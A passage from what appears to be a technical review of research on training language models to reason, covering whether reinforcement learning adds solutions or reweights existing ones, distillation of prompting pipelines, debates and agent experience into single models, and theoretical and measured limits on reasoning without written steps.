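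The reward affects what kind of search the agent learns. If the agent gets the same reward however long it takes, it has no incentive to try likely branches first. Yang and colleagues showed that when the goal is more common in some branches, the best strategy under a reward that shrinks with each step is to search those branches first. The usual reward for language models, which depends only on whether the answer is correct, likewise gives no direct incentive to search efficiently, unless a length limit cuts off long answers.

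The proof relies on an environment that signals when the agent has reached a dead end and provides "go back" as a ready-made action. Written reasoning has neither, so a model working on a mathematics problem has to judge for itself whether an approach has failed and which earlier step to return to.

Experiments on graphs are less encouraging. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues put the entire graph in the prompt and trained small transformers to find a path between two points. With carefully chosen training examples, the models learned a search method in which each layer extended the set of points known to be reachable from every point. The task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not help. Letting the models write out the search step by step did not solve the problem on larger graphs. These were small models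 trained from scratch, so the result doesn't establish a limit for large pretrained ones, but it shows that letting a model write out a search doesn't guarantee that it will learn to carry one out.

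## Whether training adds solutions or makes existing ones reliable

Reinforcement learning can make a model solve far more problems in a single call, but the score alone doesn't show what the model learned. Suppose the base model (the model before this training) solves a problem in one of every 500 samples on average, and the trained model solves it every time. To a user, that is a new ability, but drawing 500 samples from the base model and checking them with a reliable verifier would already have given a 63% chance of finding a solution.

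Whether a solution "exists" in the base model is a matter of degree. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited samples it would eventually write almost any proof. A practical test is whether the model finds a solution within a feasible number of samples. The limits in the experiments below range from 64 to 1,024 samples.

### Why crossing curves suggest reallocated probability

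Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves 60 of them 80% of the time and the other 40 never. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 48%, but its pass@k can't exceed 60% however many samples it gets. The base model's pass@k overtakes the trained model's at 18 samples and reaches 99% at 100.

A crossing of the pass@k curves suggests that training moved probability towards solutions it often rewarded and away from rarer ones. If the model solves a problem once in 500 samples, a group of eight contains a correct answer only 1.6% of the time, so GRPO rarely gets a training signal from that problem, while updates from other problems keep changing the same weights. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by the base model's success rate and attributes the loss at large k to those it solves only occasionally. *There Is No Free Lunch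 in RLVR* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model in which problems share a set of strategies. Once the strategies specialise, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem, and the curves must cross if the loss reaches the hardest problems.

However, average curves don't show which problems changed. A model can learn to solve ten problems it couldn't solve before and still fall behind at large k if it can no longer solve twenty others.

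### Evidence for reallocation

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models from before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning tasks. Other groups had trained and released most of the tuned versions, including Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. On the mathematics benchmarks, each model generated up to 128 or 1,024 samples per problem.

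The trained models led with one sample (k = 1), but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Two models known for strong results on AIME 2024 led their base models on that benchmark by up to nearly 30 points at small k, but the base models still caught up as k increased.

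Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On part of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. For two AIME problems, they found that the trained model's solutions were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own more likely answers.

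In a controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
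| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss at 256 samples was still small after 150 training steps. At about that stage, three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms tested slightly beat the base model on the test problems at 256 samples, and all six beat it on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Most of the loss came later. By step 450, with 128 problems per step, the model had gone through the training set about 29 times and was doing much better on those problems than on new ones. Some of the narrowing may therefore be overfitting to a small dataset rather than an inevitable effect of reinforcement learning.

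Less varied output explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every k they tested, so imitating a stronger teacher can add solutions even where reinforcement learning alone does not.

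Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When sampled 64 times per problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate on them was 23.5% with one sample and 60% with four. Training therefore made fairly common solutions reliable, but the result doesn't show what training does for a problem the base model solves once in 500 tries.

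Some of the measured gain had little to do with reasoning. In a related experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Du and colleagues identified activation patterns that training had strengthened, many of them linked to formatting such as step breaks. Adding these patterns to the untrained model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Answers counted only if they appeared in a particular wrapper. Without that requirement, the untrained model scored 27.5% and the trained one 30.8%. Prompting can have a similar effect. In another of their tests, adding worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the trained model reached without examples. On the harder MATH-500, the examples recovered only about a third of the gain from training.

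### Evidence that training can add solutions

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known argument that longer reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. It reported new reasoning patterns after prolonged training, and suggested that earlier experiments had missed this because they stayed within one subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the ProRL team also acknowledged some loss in pass@k, so its results don't simply contradict those of Yue and colleagues. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reported statistically significant improvements in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on LiveCodeBench.

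Du and colleagues found some evidence that longer training helps. After their model's progress seemed to have levelled off, they trained it for another 2,000 steps without decaying the learning rate. Accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They did not test whether the base model could already solve the additional problems if given more samples.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make unsolved problems usable for training. Each of their three rounds had three stages:

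1. They drew 256 samples per problem, repeated this with three random seeds, and sorted the problems by how many samples the first correct answer took.
2. They chose ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 samples and ten that it did not solve within 256. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to these 20, and the model trained on them.
3. They ran GRPO on a range of problems that was hard but still included enough solvable ones to provide a training signal.

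Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a base model had failed a test problem in all 256 samples. The trained models solved 226 of these within 256 samples but failed 38 that their base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

Because training used the teacher's solutions, the gain reflects distillation as well as reinforcement learning. The base scores also look suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, already a trained reasoning model, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 with one sample, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. Cut-off or badly formatted answers could explain this, in which case some "new" solutions may be answers that the grader previously couldn't read. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model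 can't solve a problem. A model that solves it once in 500 samples on average has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

### Do lucky answers inflate large-k scores?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time. Models don't guess evenly across that range, but the calculation shows how a model can get a problem right by luck when k is large.

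Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that test came out after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

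A reward for correct answers can improve reasoning if sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20%. In a large group, GRPO then gives sound solutions an average advantage of about +0.70 and flawed ones −0.70, which makes sound reasoning more common on the training problems. This doesn't show that the sound solutions are new, since the model has to sample them before training can reward them.

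Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand for problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems with easily guessed answers, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six.

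The two AIME 2024 results conflict, but they come from different models and different judges. The hand check covers very few problems. The automated judge covers far more but makes mistakes, and if it tends to reject valid but untidy reasoning, it may underrate the base model. Programming is a useful check because a program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing on programming problems, while *AceReason-Nemotron* found a lasting lead for the trained model.

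### What could explain the conflict

Longer training may help only if there are enough varied problems to learn from, as the ProRL team's explanation implies. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the strengthening in activation patterns happened in the first 50 steps, mostly in patterns linked to formatting, while reasoning improved more slowly, so short runs could miss new abilities. But in the experiment with 2,000 Omni-MATH problems, longer training lowered pass@256.

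The choice of test limits what an experiment can find. Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 samples, which left only about 19 problems where training could add solutions. Wen and colleagues mention a study that found the usual crossing of pass@k curves on mathematics but different patterns on complex puzzles.

The base model's starting success rate probably matters most. At 23.5%, a group of eight samples usually contains both correct and wrong answers, so GRPO can quickly make the correct ones common. At one in 500, all eight samples are almost always wrong, and GRPO gets no signal from the problem. To solve it, the model has to transfer something from easier problems or get outside help, as in the curriculum study. The studies differ in starting success rate, transfer and outside help, so comparing them can't establish how much each one contributes.

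### How much of the gain remains at equal output length?

All the pass@k comparisons above count samples, not tokens. A trained reasoning model often writes much longer answers, and some of its advantage may come from the extra length. If it writes 30 times as many tokens as the base model, one answer takes roughly as much compute as 30 base samples, although the base samples also need a verifier to choose among them.

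In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much of the improvement comes from longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. For each benchmark, he plotted the reasoning model's score against the logarithm of its output length and fitted a straight line. He then used the line to predict the reasoning model's score at the base model's output length. He treated the difference between this predicted score and the base model's actual score as the gain at equal length, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

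| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These figures come from one pair of older models, and Anthropic has not confirmed that one was the base of the other. If the newer model also had better pretraining, the equal-length gain from reinforcement learning would be even smaller. The straight-line fit is also a weakness, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. Ord acknowledges that a curve would fit better near those limits, but says the equal-length gain would still be by far the smaller part of the improvement. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI had used the same data to suggest a roughly even split. They compared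 the base model with the reasoning model when its thinking mode was off, but the reasoning model still wrote about twice as much.

The percentages don't measure how much reinforcement learning contributed overall. Training also taught the model to use long answers well, and the comparison doesn't include a base model writing answers of that length. Without the training, 30 times as many tokens might have helped far less.

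### Best-of-N as a forecast

If training mainly reallocates probability, the base model's pass@N is roughly an upper limit on what a single call can score after training, and the trained model may fall well short of it. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, perfect selection from 256 samples would have raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the Omni-MATH test problems from 10.2% to 69.1%. After 150 steps of GRPO, the model scored 25.1% with one sample, which is about 25% of the possible gain. On MATH500, it achieved 65% of the possible gain. A real pipeline's best-of-N score can be far below pass@N when selection is weak, as happened with o1-ioi, so it isn't a limit in the same way.

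If training can add solutions, a forecaster can't rule out an ability just because the pipeline has never shown it. In the curriculum study, 42% of the previously unsolved cases became solvable, though only within 256 samples and with a teacher's help. Lucky answers can cause the opposite error, overestimating what training can achieve, because they raise the pipeline's score without showing a sound method that training could reinforce. A best-of-N score is therefore a better guide when the verifier also checks the reasoning or the answers are hard to guess.

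Ord's result means that a forecast also needs to state how many tokens the model can write. A single call may match a pipeline's score only when it can write tens of times as many tokens as the base model did, so a test that limits it to short answers could miss most of the gain.

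## Training one model on the output of prompt chains and agent debates

Best-of-N only selects among answers the model already gives. Other pipelines change what the model reads before it answers, by adding a clearer version of the question, criticism from other copies of the model, or a record of earlier attempts. A developer can then train the model to answer as if it had read the added text.

### System 2 distillation

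Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried this in July 2024 with four prompting methods. In psychology, System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow and deliberate. For a language model, they call a direct answer System 1 and any method that generates intermediate text System 2. Their teacher and student were the same model, Llama-2-70B-chat. The procedure has three steps:

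1. Run the full prompting method on questions without an answer key, and save only the final answers.
2. Keep the consistent answers. For short answers, this means sampling several times and taking the majority. For a judgment between two texts, it means swapping their order and requiring the same winner.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved answer directly from the original question.

In Rephrase and Respond, the model restates a question and then answers the new version. In System 2 Attention, the model rewrites the prompt to remove irrelevant or biased material, such as a user's mistaken opinion. In Branch-Solve-Merge, used here to judge which of two chatbot answers is better, the model lists criteria, scores the answers on each one separately, and averages the scores. The fourth method is chain-of-thought prompting.

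| Method | Test | Bare model | Full method | Trained model | Tokens per answer (bare / full / trained) | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond | Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 27 / 42 / 26 | 4.7 |
| Rephrase and Respond | Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 62 / 112 / 50 | 0.93 |
| System 2 Attention | Questions with a biased opinion added | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 165 / 147 / 56 | 1.2 |
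| Branch-Solve-Merge | Agreement with people, OASST2 | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 4 / 2,118 / 4 | 1.5 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | Agreement with people, MT-bench | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% | 4 / 2,063 / 4 | 1.2 |
| Chain of thought | GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 57 / 270 / 18 | about 0 |

A trained model can beat the full method partly because the filter makes the training answers better than a single run of the method. Without the filter, the last-letter score was 87.5% instead of 98.0%. Fine-tuning also teaches the model what a task requires. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered by the same vote, it scored 69.5% on last letters, so more than half of the 68-point gain didn't require rephrasing. On coin flips, the same training produced a score of only 54.5%, so rephrasing did matter there.

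Branch-Solve-Merge is the clearest success, because the distilled model's four-token answers leave no room for written reasoning. The coin-flip model's answers averaged 50 tokens, far more than a yes or no needs, so it may still have written some reasoning first.

Chain-of-thought reasoning on mathematics did not transfer at all. The distilled model scored about 7%, probably because a word problem takes several calculations that depend on one another, and the model had to finish them all before writing the answer. Errors in the training data are a less likely cause, since 56.8% of the training answers were correct and a model that imitated them perfectly would have scored about 57%. Yu and colleagues note that removing the written steps gradually can work much better, though still not as well as writing them out.

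Long written reasoning has since become a normal part of a single call. In the 2026 work described next, the model still writes out its reasoning but is trained to work without other agents or a record of earlier attempts.

### AgentArk: learning from debates

In a debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, February 2026) trained single models on records of such debates. Five agents debated each question for up to three rounds, and another agent summarized the final answer. A separate 72-billion-parameter model checked each agent's final answer, but not its reasoning, against the answer key. The selection favored records in which an agent corrected an initial mistake after criticism. This process produced about 2 million reasoning records for 342,000 questions, mostly on medicine and mathematics.

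The experimenters compared three ways of training on these records:

- **Supervised traces:** fine-tune the student on an agent's successful reasoning and final answer.
- **Varied traces:** have another model pick up to three correct solutions that take different approaches, and fine-tune on all of them.
- **Step-level rewards:** train a reward model to prefer steps that agree with the debate's consensus, then run GRPO with its scores as the reward.

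The trained models scored 4.8% higher on average than before. Gains averaged 4–6% on the kind of test used in training and 1–3% on others. These appear to be relative figures, since the largest in-domain gain, 30%, matches Gemma-7B's rise from 51.1% to 66.3%. The gain depended heavily on the student, as the GSM8K scores after training on Qwen3-32B's debates about GSM8K problems show:

| Student | Before training | Supervised traces | Varied traces | Step-level rewards |
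|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9% | 39.0% | 48.7% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 69.7% | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 77.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 89.1% |

Step-level rewards helped all five student models, but varied traces helped four of them more. Qwen3-8B gained at most 0.9 points, about the size of the sampling error on GSM8K's roughly 1,300 test problems.

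In the cleanest test of whether a model can learn from debate, Qwen3-8B trained on debates among its own copies. Step-level rewards raised its GSM8K score by only 0.25 points, and both kinds of fine-tuning lowered it by more than a point. In another test, Qwen3-8B trained on answers that Qwen3-32B wrote independently, with a vote but no debate, and its score changed by less than about half a point. Much of the average gain may therefore come from learning from a larger or different model rather than from debate.

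On medical questions, training on the answer key alone worked about as well as training on debates, or better. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on the medical exam benchmark MedMCQA from 59.7% to 63.0%, while the best debate method reached 63.1%. Gemma-7B reached 57.1% with answers alone and at most 51.4% with debates. But on GSM8K, training on answers alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 88.2% to 81.4%. Training for mathematics seems to require written reasoning, which is consistent with the failure of System 2 distillation on the same benchmark.

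Luo and colleagues' scores don't support their conclusion that the size of the reward model matters more than the size of the student. The smallest student averaged 42.63% on GSM8K whether the reward model had 0.6 billion or 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter student averaged 88.52% with the small reward model and 88.59% with the large one. Student size also affected how much extra agents helped. Increasing the debate from 5 agents to 10 or 20 gave the larger student modest, diminishing gains, while the smallest student gained nothing and sometimes got worse.

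They also describe the trained model as reproducing a debate within a single forward pass, but their example shows reasoning within a single call. Asked how many eggs a girl has, the trained model lists 5 green, 10 blue, 9 pink and 3 yellow in numbered steps, then gives the total of 27. All five agents in the debate printed next to it reach 27 without disagreeing, so the example doesn't show a correction either.

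It isn't clear how much debate adds. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that a single agent does better than multi-agent systems on questions that require linking several facts, if both use the same number of thinking tokens.

Distillation can also make a multi-agent pipeline cheaper without removing it. In *Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications*, Dashore, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) replaced the 70-billion-parameter model behind a car-sales chatbot with a 10-billion-parameter student. The student more than doubled the system's throughput and passed all 120 end-to-end test scenarios. But the program still calls the student in five separate roles, so the student has not internalised the pipeline.

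### Context distillation and on-policy distillation

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if it had read a text that it no longer sees. The teacher reads the input x together with extra text c, which might be an instruction, a document or notes from earlier attempts. The student, often a copy of the same model, reads only x. Training minimises

KL(p_teacher(· | x, c), p_student(· | x)).

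In the usual version, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher scores each token. Ai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WDL-OPD*, give the score for token y_t as

A_t = log p_teacher(y_t) − log p_student(y_t),

where both models have read the text so far. The two methods combine easily if the teacher also reads c.

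Suppose that a software project's tests run only with the command "make test", and that the teacher has this fact in its notes. The teacher gives "make test" a probability of 90% and the more common "pytest" 10%, while the student gives them 20% and 80%. If each command is treated as one token, the student's "pytest" scores ln 0.1 − ln 0.8, or about −2.08, and "make test" about +1.50. Training therefore shifts probability towards "make test" at this point in the text, whereas GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage.

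Letting the student write the training text gives it guidance on its own mistakes, as in the board-game experiments, but makes training less stable because each update changes the text that the next update learns from. Ai and colleagues found that on-policy distillation raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 from 54.4% to 63.0%. On programming, all six of their runs with a model of that size got worse or developed faults such as endless repetition. The teachers in these experiments were stronger models that were given no extra text. Training two students together gave better results, but the runs differed in their starting models and training data, so the cause is uncertain.

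A debate can also supply the teacher's extra information. In *MAD-OPD* (2026), which uses on-policy distillation, two teachers answer a question separately, then read both answers and revise their own.

### Experience Distillation

Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, used context distillation in July to train a model on its own trial and error. They call the method Experience Distillation and tested it on 749 software tasks, such as repairing a reported bug. It works as follows:

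1. The model attempts each task repeatedly, with its earlier attempts and the test results in view. The experimenters keep one record per task in which the model succeeded after more than one attempt. The average record is about 82,000 tokens long.
2. A teacher, which is the same model with a condensed version of the record in its context, returns to each point in the record and writes what it would do next.
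3. The student learns to predict the teacher's decisions without seeing the condensed record.

After each of the teacher's new decisions, the training text continues with the original action and its real result. The new decisions are never executed, so this stage needs no further attempts at the task.

| Version of the model | Software tasks solved with one try | Retained gain | Average score on six text games | Retained gain |
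|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 5.3% | 0 | 18.5 | 0 |
| Model with the record in its context | 76.4% | 1 | 45.6 | 1 |
| Plain fine-tuning on the record | 8.0% | 0.038 | 17.8 | −0.026 |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 0.648 | 43.8 | 0.934 |

The difference between the two training methods probably comes from the teacher's hindsight. Suppose the model edits the wrong file, the tests fail, and it then edits the right one. Plain fine-tuning on this record trains the model to edit the wrong file first. The teacher has access to the end of the record, so from the same starting point it can edit the right file first, and the student learns to do that instead.

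The results depend heavily on the quality of the teacher's decisions. On the text game *Detective*, asking the teacher to reason at length before each decision raised the retained gain from 0.35 to 0.73. Letting it continue for several steps by imagining the game's replies made the results worse on average. In one imagined game, the teacher typed "dance" and imagined a reply that dancing was impossible but still earned ten points, so it tried singing next.

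An on-policy version retained 9.1% of the gain on one text game and 0.4% on another, while the ordinary version retained more than 96%. Gou and colleagues suspect that, without the record, the student rarely made good moves that the teacher could reward. On-policy training worked better than fine-tuning in the earlier experiments with board-game search, where each answer concerned a single position. In a text game, a poor move also affects which situations the student reaches next.

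The 749 test tasks were the same ones used in training, and every record included a fix that had passed. The 51.4% therefore measures how well the model can reuse solutions to tasks it has already solved. On 494 new software tasks, the model's success rate rose from 4.6% to 8.8% with one try and from 20.4% to 26.1% with five. The one-try gain was almost the same for projects in the training set as for unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the model learned some general habits as well as project-specific facts.

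### Comparing the methods

| | System 2 distillation | AgentArk | Experience Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Same model with extra prompts | Five debating agents, usually from a larger model | Same model with a record of earlier attempts |
| Retained gain | About 0 on mathematics, at least 0.93 on the other tests | No comparable figure | 0.65 on software, 0.93 on text games |
| Were the test tasks in the training set? | No | No | Yes |
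| Gain on new tasks | 44 points on MT-bench | 1–3% on average | 4.2 points on new software tasks |
| Main training cost | Repeated runs of the prompts | Up to 15 debate answers per question, then 6 to 160 GPU-hours | Repeated attempts at each task, then about 172 million tokens from the teacher |

The retained gains aren't directly comparable. For System 2 distillation, the full method's score comes from a single run, while the training answers had passed a consistency filter. For Experience Distillation, the reference score of 76.4% comes from a model that could read a successful fix. AgentArk has no comparable figure because most of its students were smaller than the models that debated. Debates among Qwen3-8B's own copies avoid that problem, but the gain from them was too small to be meaningful.

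The gains on new tasks aren't directly comparable either. The judge trained with Branch-Solve-Merge faced new questions on MT-bench, but it was still choosing between two chatbot answers. Part of its 44-point gain came from becoming more consistent, as its verdict depended on the order of the answers in 81% of cases before training and 9% afterwards. The new software tasks required finding new solutions, and the gain was much smaller.

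The judge also has the clearest token savings. Its training set held 19,672 pairs of answers, each judged in both orders using about 2,100 tokens. Not counting fine-tuning, the judge would need to make about 39,000 new judgments to save as many tokens as it took to produce that set. Training with step-level rewards in AgentArk took about 27 times as many GPU-hours as training on supervised traces, and neither figure includes the compute for running the debates.

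Gou and colleagues emphasise the reduction in attempts rather than tokens. On the software tasks, PPO reached only 17.7% with 9.6 times as many attempts as Experience Distillation. They also report that GRPO used 57 times as many attempts on the text games, but GRPO reached its best score about halfway through its run. Counting only the attempts up to that point reduces the ratio to about 31. The software comparison again uses tasks from the training set. A developer who already has a working fix rarely needs the model to solve the same task again, so the training is worthwhile mainly if it helps on new tasks, where the model still failed more than 90% of the time when given one try.

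## How much reasoning fits in one forward pass

Most of the language models described so far still write out their reasoning after training. If a developer removes the written steps too, the whole calculation has to fit into the network's layers. Every pass goes through the same number of layers, which limits how many steps can depend on one another.

### Why the number of layers matters

Each layer of a transformer updates the vector at every position in the text, using the previous layer's output at that position and earlier ones. A layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer prompt adds computation but no sequential steps. Generating a token does add sequential steps, because the model can feed a result from the top layer back into the bottom layer on the next pass.

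Suppose a prompt lists numbered boxes, each containing a note with the number of another box, and asks which box you reach if you start at box 1 and follow n notes. A model that writes its steps can name each box in turn, which takes one lookup per step. Without written steps, the simplest method uses one layer per lookup, so a 40-layer network can follow about 40 notes. A better method works on all the boxes at once. One layer finds where two notes lead from every box, the next joins pairs of these jumps into jumps of four, and ten layers are enough for 1,024 notes. This count ignores the restriction that each position can read only the text before it. Even this method runs out of layers if n keeps growing, whereas a model that writes its steps can write more of them.

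### What the circuit results prove

Complexity theorists study limits of this kind with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length n (no faster than some fixed power of n), but a single gate can read any number of inputs and take a majority vote. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the range of solvable problems grows with the number of written steps:

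| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and no known practical example |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can decide in one reading of the input |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Following the notes is a special case of finding a route through a network of one-way links. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model can solve the general problem with about n² written steps, but can't solve it at every size with no written steps or only about log n.

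Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar limits for systems of linear equations and arithmetic expressions, both in the same kind of modular arithmetic as the (3 + 4) × 5 − 6 example. For any fixed number of layers, there is a problem size at which a network can't always give the right answer directly, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the problem size. With written steps, five layers of fixed width are enough for arithmetic expressions of any length.

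Those proofs let the network store numbers more precisely as the input gets longer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes the precision, which is closer to how real hardware works. Without written steps, such a network can't tell whether a long enough string contains an odd number of ones. It can simulate any circuit of T gates if it writes T steps, because each token can record the output of one gate.

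The limits on arithmetic and equations depend on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input grows. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also uses an idealised form of attention and a modified normalisation step. Most importantly for practice, the theorems imply that a given network must fail at some problem size, but don't identify that size.

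### Where the limit falls in real networks

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this size for small transformers. The task was to combine n operations, each from the same set of 60, into a single equivalent operation. The order matters, as it does when you rotate an object several times. According to the theory, once n is large enough, a network that writes no intermediate steps can do no better than guessing, which gets 1 in 60 right.

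To help the networks learn, the experimenters gave them the correct running result at every position during training. A two-layer network tracked about 8 operations, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. These networks tracked far more than one operation per layer, so they must have combined several in parallel. Four-layer networks that wrote out each running result were always right, even with 128 operations. When the experimenters replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60.

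Depth doesn't explain every failure in these experiments. Networks trained to write only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing. A four-layer network that can track 30 operations has more than enough layers to combine two, so training must have failed to find a way to do it. Four-layer networks without written steps reached only 25% at n = 128 on a related task that has a fixed-depth solution, and He and colleagues blame training there too.

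Large pretrained models fell even further short of the theoretical limit. Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were given the task in words. With full written reasoning, the largest solved 62% of problems with four operations and 29% with eight. Without written steps, no model scored above 3% at any problem length. These models have far more layers than a four-operation problem has operations, and they did just as badly on related tasks that a fixed-depth circuit can solve.

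On MATH-500, He and colleagues let four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finish their reasoning, replaced the reasoning with filler, and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and the largest solved the most. On AIME 2024, the largest model's accuracy fell by 82 points.

A partial chain helped mainly when it already contained the answer. Given the first half of its reasoning, the largest model solved 33% of the AIME 2024 problems, and that half already contained the correct answer for 38% of them. The model therefore seems to have done little of the remaining work internally. However, these reasoning models had not been trained to answer without their chains, and scores can be much higher after suitable training.

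### Removing the written steps by stages

Implicit chain of thought means training a model with written reasoning steps so that it can later answer without them. In the original method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a teacher model wrote out its reasoning. A separate network, the emulator, learned to predict the teacher's hidden states (the vectors its layers compute) from the question alone, and a student model learned to answer from those predictions.

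Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced this with a simpler procedure. They first trained a model to write out its intermediate steps. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, it would write the partial products 48 and 360, then the answer 408. They then deleted the steps from the beginning, a few tokens at a time, and trained the model on what remained until it went straight from the question to the answer. Each deletion changes the task suddenly and can destabilise training, so they reset the optimiser's running statistics after each one and occasionally deleted a few extra tokens ahead of schedule.

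The next table compares the results. For staged removal, the retained gain is calculated with a model trained on answers alone as the bare model and the model with written steps in place of the pipeline.

| Task and model | Answers alone | 2023 method | Staged removal | Written steps | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 29% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
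| 5 × 5-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 1% | 10% | 95% | 100% | 0.95 |
| 9 × 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0% | – | 99% | 100% | 0.99 |
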